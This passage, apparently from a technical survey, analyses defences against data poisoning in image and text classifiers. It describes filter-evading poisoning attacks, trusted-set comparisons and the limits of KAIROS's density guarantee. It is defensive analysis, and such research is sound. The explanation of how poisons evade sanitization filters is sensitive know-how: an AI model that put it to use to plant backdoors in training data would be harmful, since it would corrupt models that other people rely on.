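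Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed attacks to evade filters. In general terms, the attacker looks for the most harmful examples that the filter will still accept. With 3% poison, these attacks evaded five common defences, including ones based on nearest neighbours and training loss. They raised the error of linear classifiers from 3% to 24% on Enron spam emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. A filter's success against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is therefore poor evidence that it can stop attacks that were. Most tests of LAVA and KAIROS use attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

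The limit on harm also covers correctly labelled poisons, since it applies to every example inside the region. But it's little help against the attacks in the LAVA warning. It limits average loss, so a model can stay within the limit and still have a backdoor. It also assumes that the attacker adds examples to a clean dataset, whereas unlearnable examples replace the clean data. For a deep network, the limit is also hard to compute, and training isn't guaranteed to find the lowest loss.

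### Whether a trusted set supplies the missing knowledge

A trusted set gives the developer some of the information that was missing in the hat example. Suppose one in 1,000 trusted cat pictures shows a hat. A training set with 5,000 cats should then include about five hats, so if it has 50, about 45 are unexplained. The developer can't tell which ones are extra, but removing all 50 would discard only about five innocent pictures. The extra hats could still be innocent if the training images come from a different source than the trusted ones.

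Comparing the training data with a trusted set can reveal a poisoning pattern only if the pattern is rarer in the trusted set and the filter's features respond to it. If the pattern is a hat, for example, a feature extractor that ignores hats would give the same result for both sets.

A small trusted set can also miss natural patterns. If one cat in 1,000 wears a hat, a trusted set of 300 cats has about a 74% chance of including no hats, and the filter might then treat every hat as planted. No trusted set helps against the tennis ball, because the pattern is natural and a clean set from the same source contains it too.

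### The density condition behind KAIROS

KAIROS, which scores an image by its similarity to the trusted set minus its similarity to the rest of the training data, comes with a formal version of these conditions. Let P be the density of trusted images at a point in feature space and Q the density of training images. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and for any ε and r above zero, some kernel gives a negative score to every image for which

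Q − P ≥ ε everywhere within a distance r

To apply this to clean-label poisons, suppose the training data would match the trusted set exactly if the attacker hadn't altered a share p of the images. Let R₀ be the density of those images before the change and R their density afterwards. Then

Q − P = p × (R − R₀)

so the guarantee covers a poison only if R − R₀ is at least ε/p throughout its neighbourhood. Three cases follow:

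- If the extractor doesn't respond to the change, R equals R₀ and the difference is zero everywhere. No kernel and no amount of data can then reveal the poison.
- If the change moves the images to a place where there are no clean ones, R₀ is zero there and R must be at least ε/p. For *Narcissus*, with p at 0.05%, that is 2,000 × ε, so the poisons must be tightly clustered. If the attacker alters the whole dataset, R only has to reach ε.
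- If the change moves the images towards the middle of their own class, the training data become slightly too dense there. KAIROS then lowers the scores of all images in that area, including clean ones.

Even when a poison meets the density condition, the guarantee doesn't apply to KAIROS as Zhu and colleagues ran it. The proof needs a kernel width below r/√n, where n is the number of features. A ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so the width must be less than about 1/23 of r. The experiments set the width to the median distance between two images, so r would have to be more than about 23 times that distance. A neighbourhood that large would normally contain the whole dataset, and the training data can't be denser than the trusted data everywhere because each density integrates to one.

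A much narrower kernel would fit the proof but wouldn't work well on real data. With 512 features, hardly any trusted image would be close enough to affect the score, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that narrow kernels give unreliable estimates on finite samples.

The case for KAIROS therefore depends on its test results. In one CIFAR-10 example, a cutoff near zero separated noisy images from clean ones almost perfectly, while LAVA's scores for the two groups overlapped. To get similar evidence for clean-label poisons, a developer could poison some trusted images with known attacks and check whether the extractor places them away from the rest.
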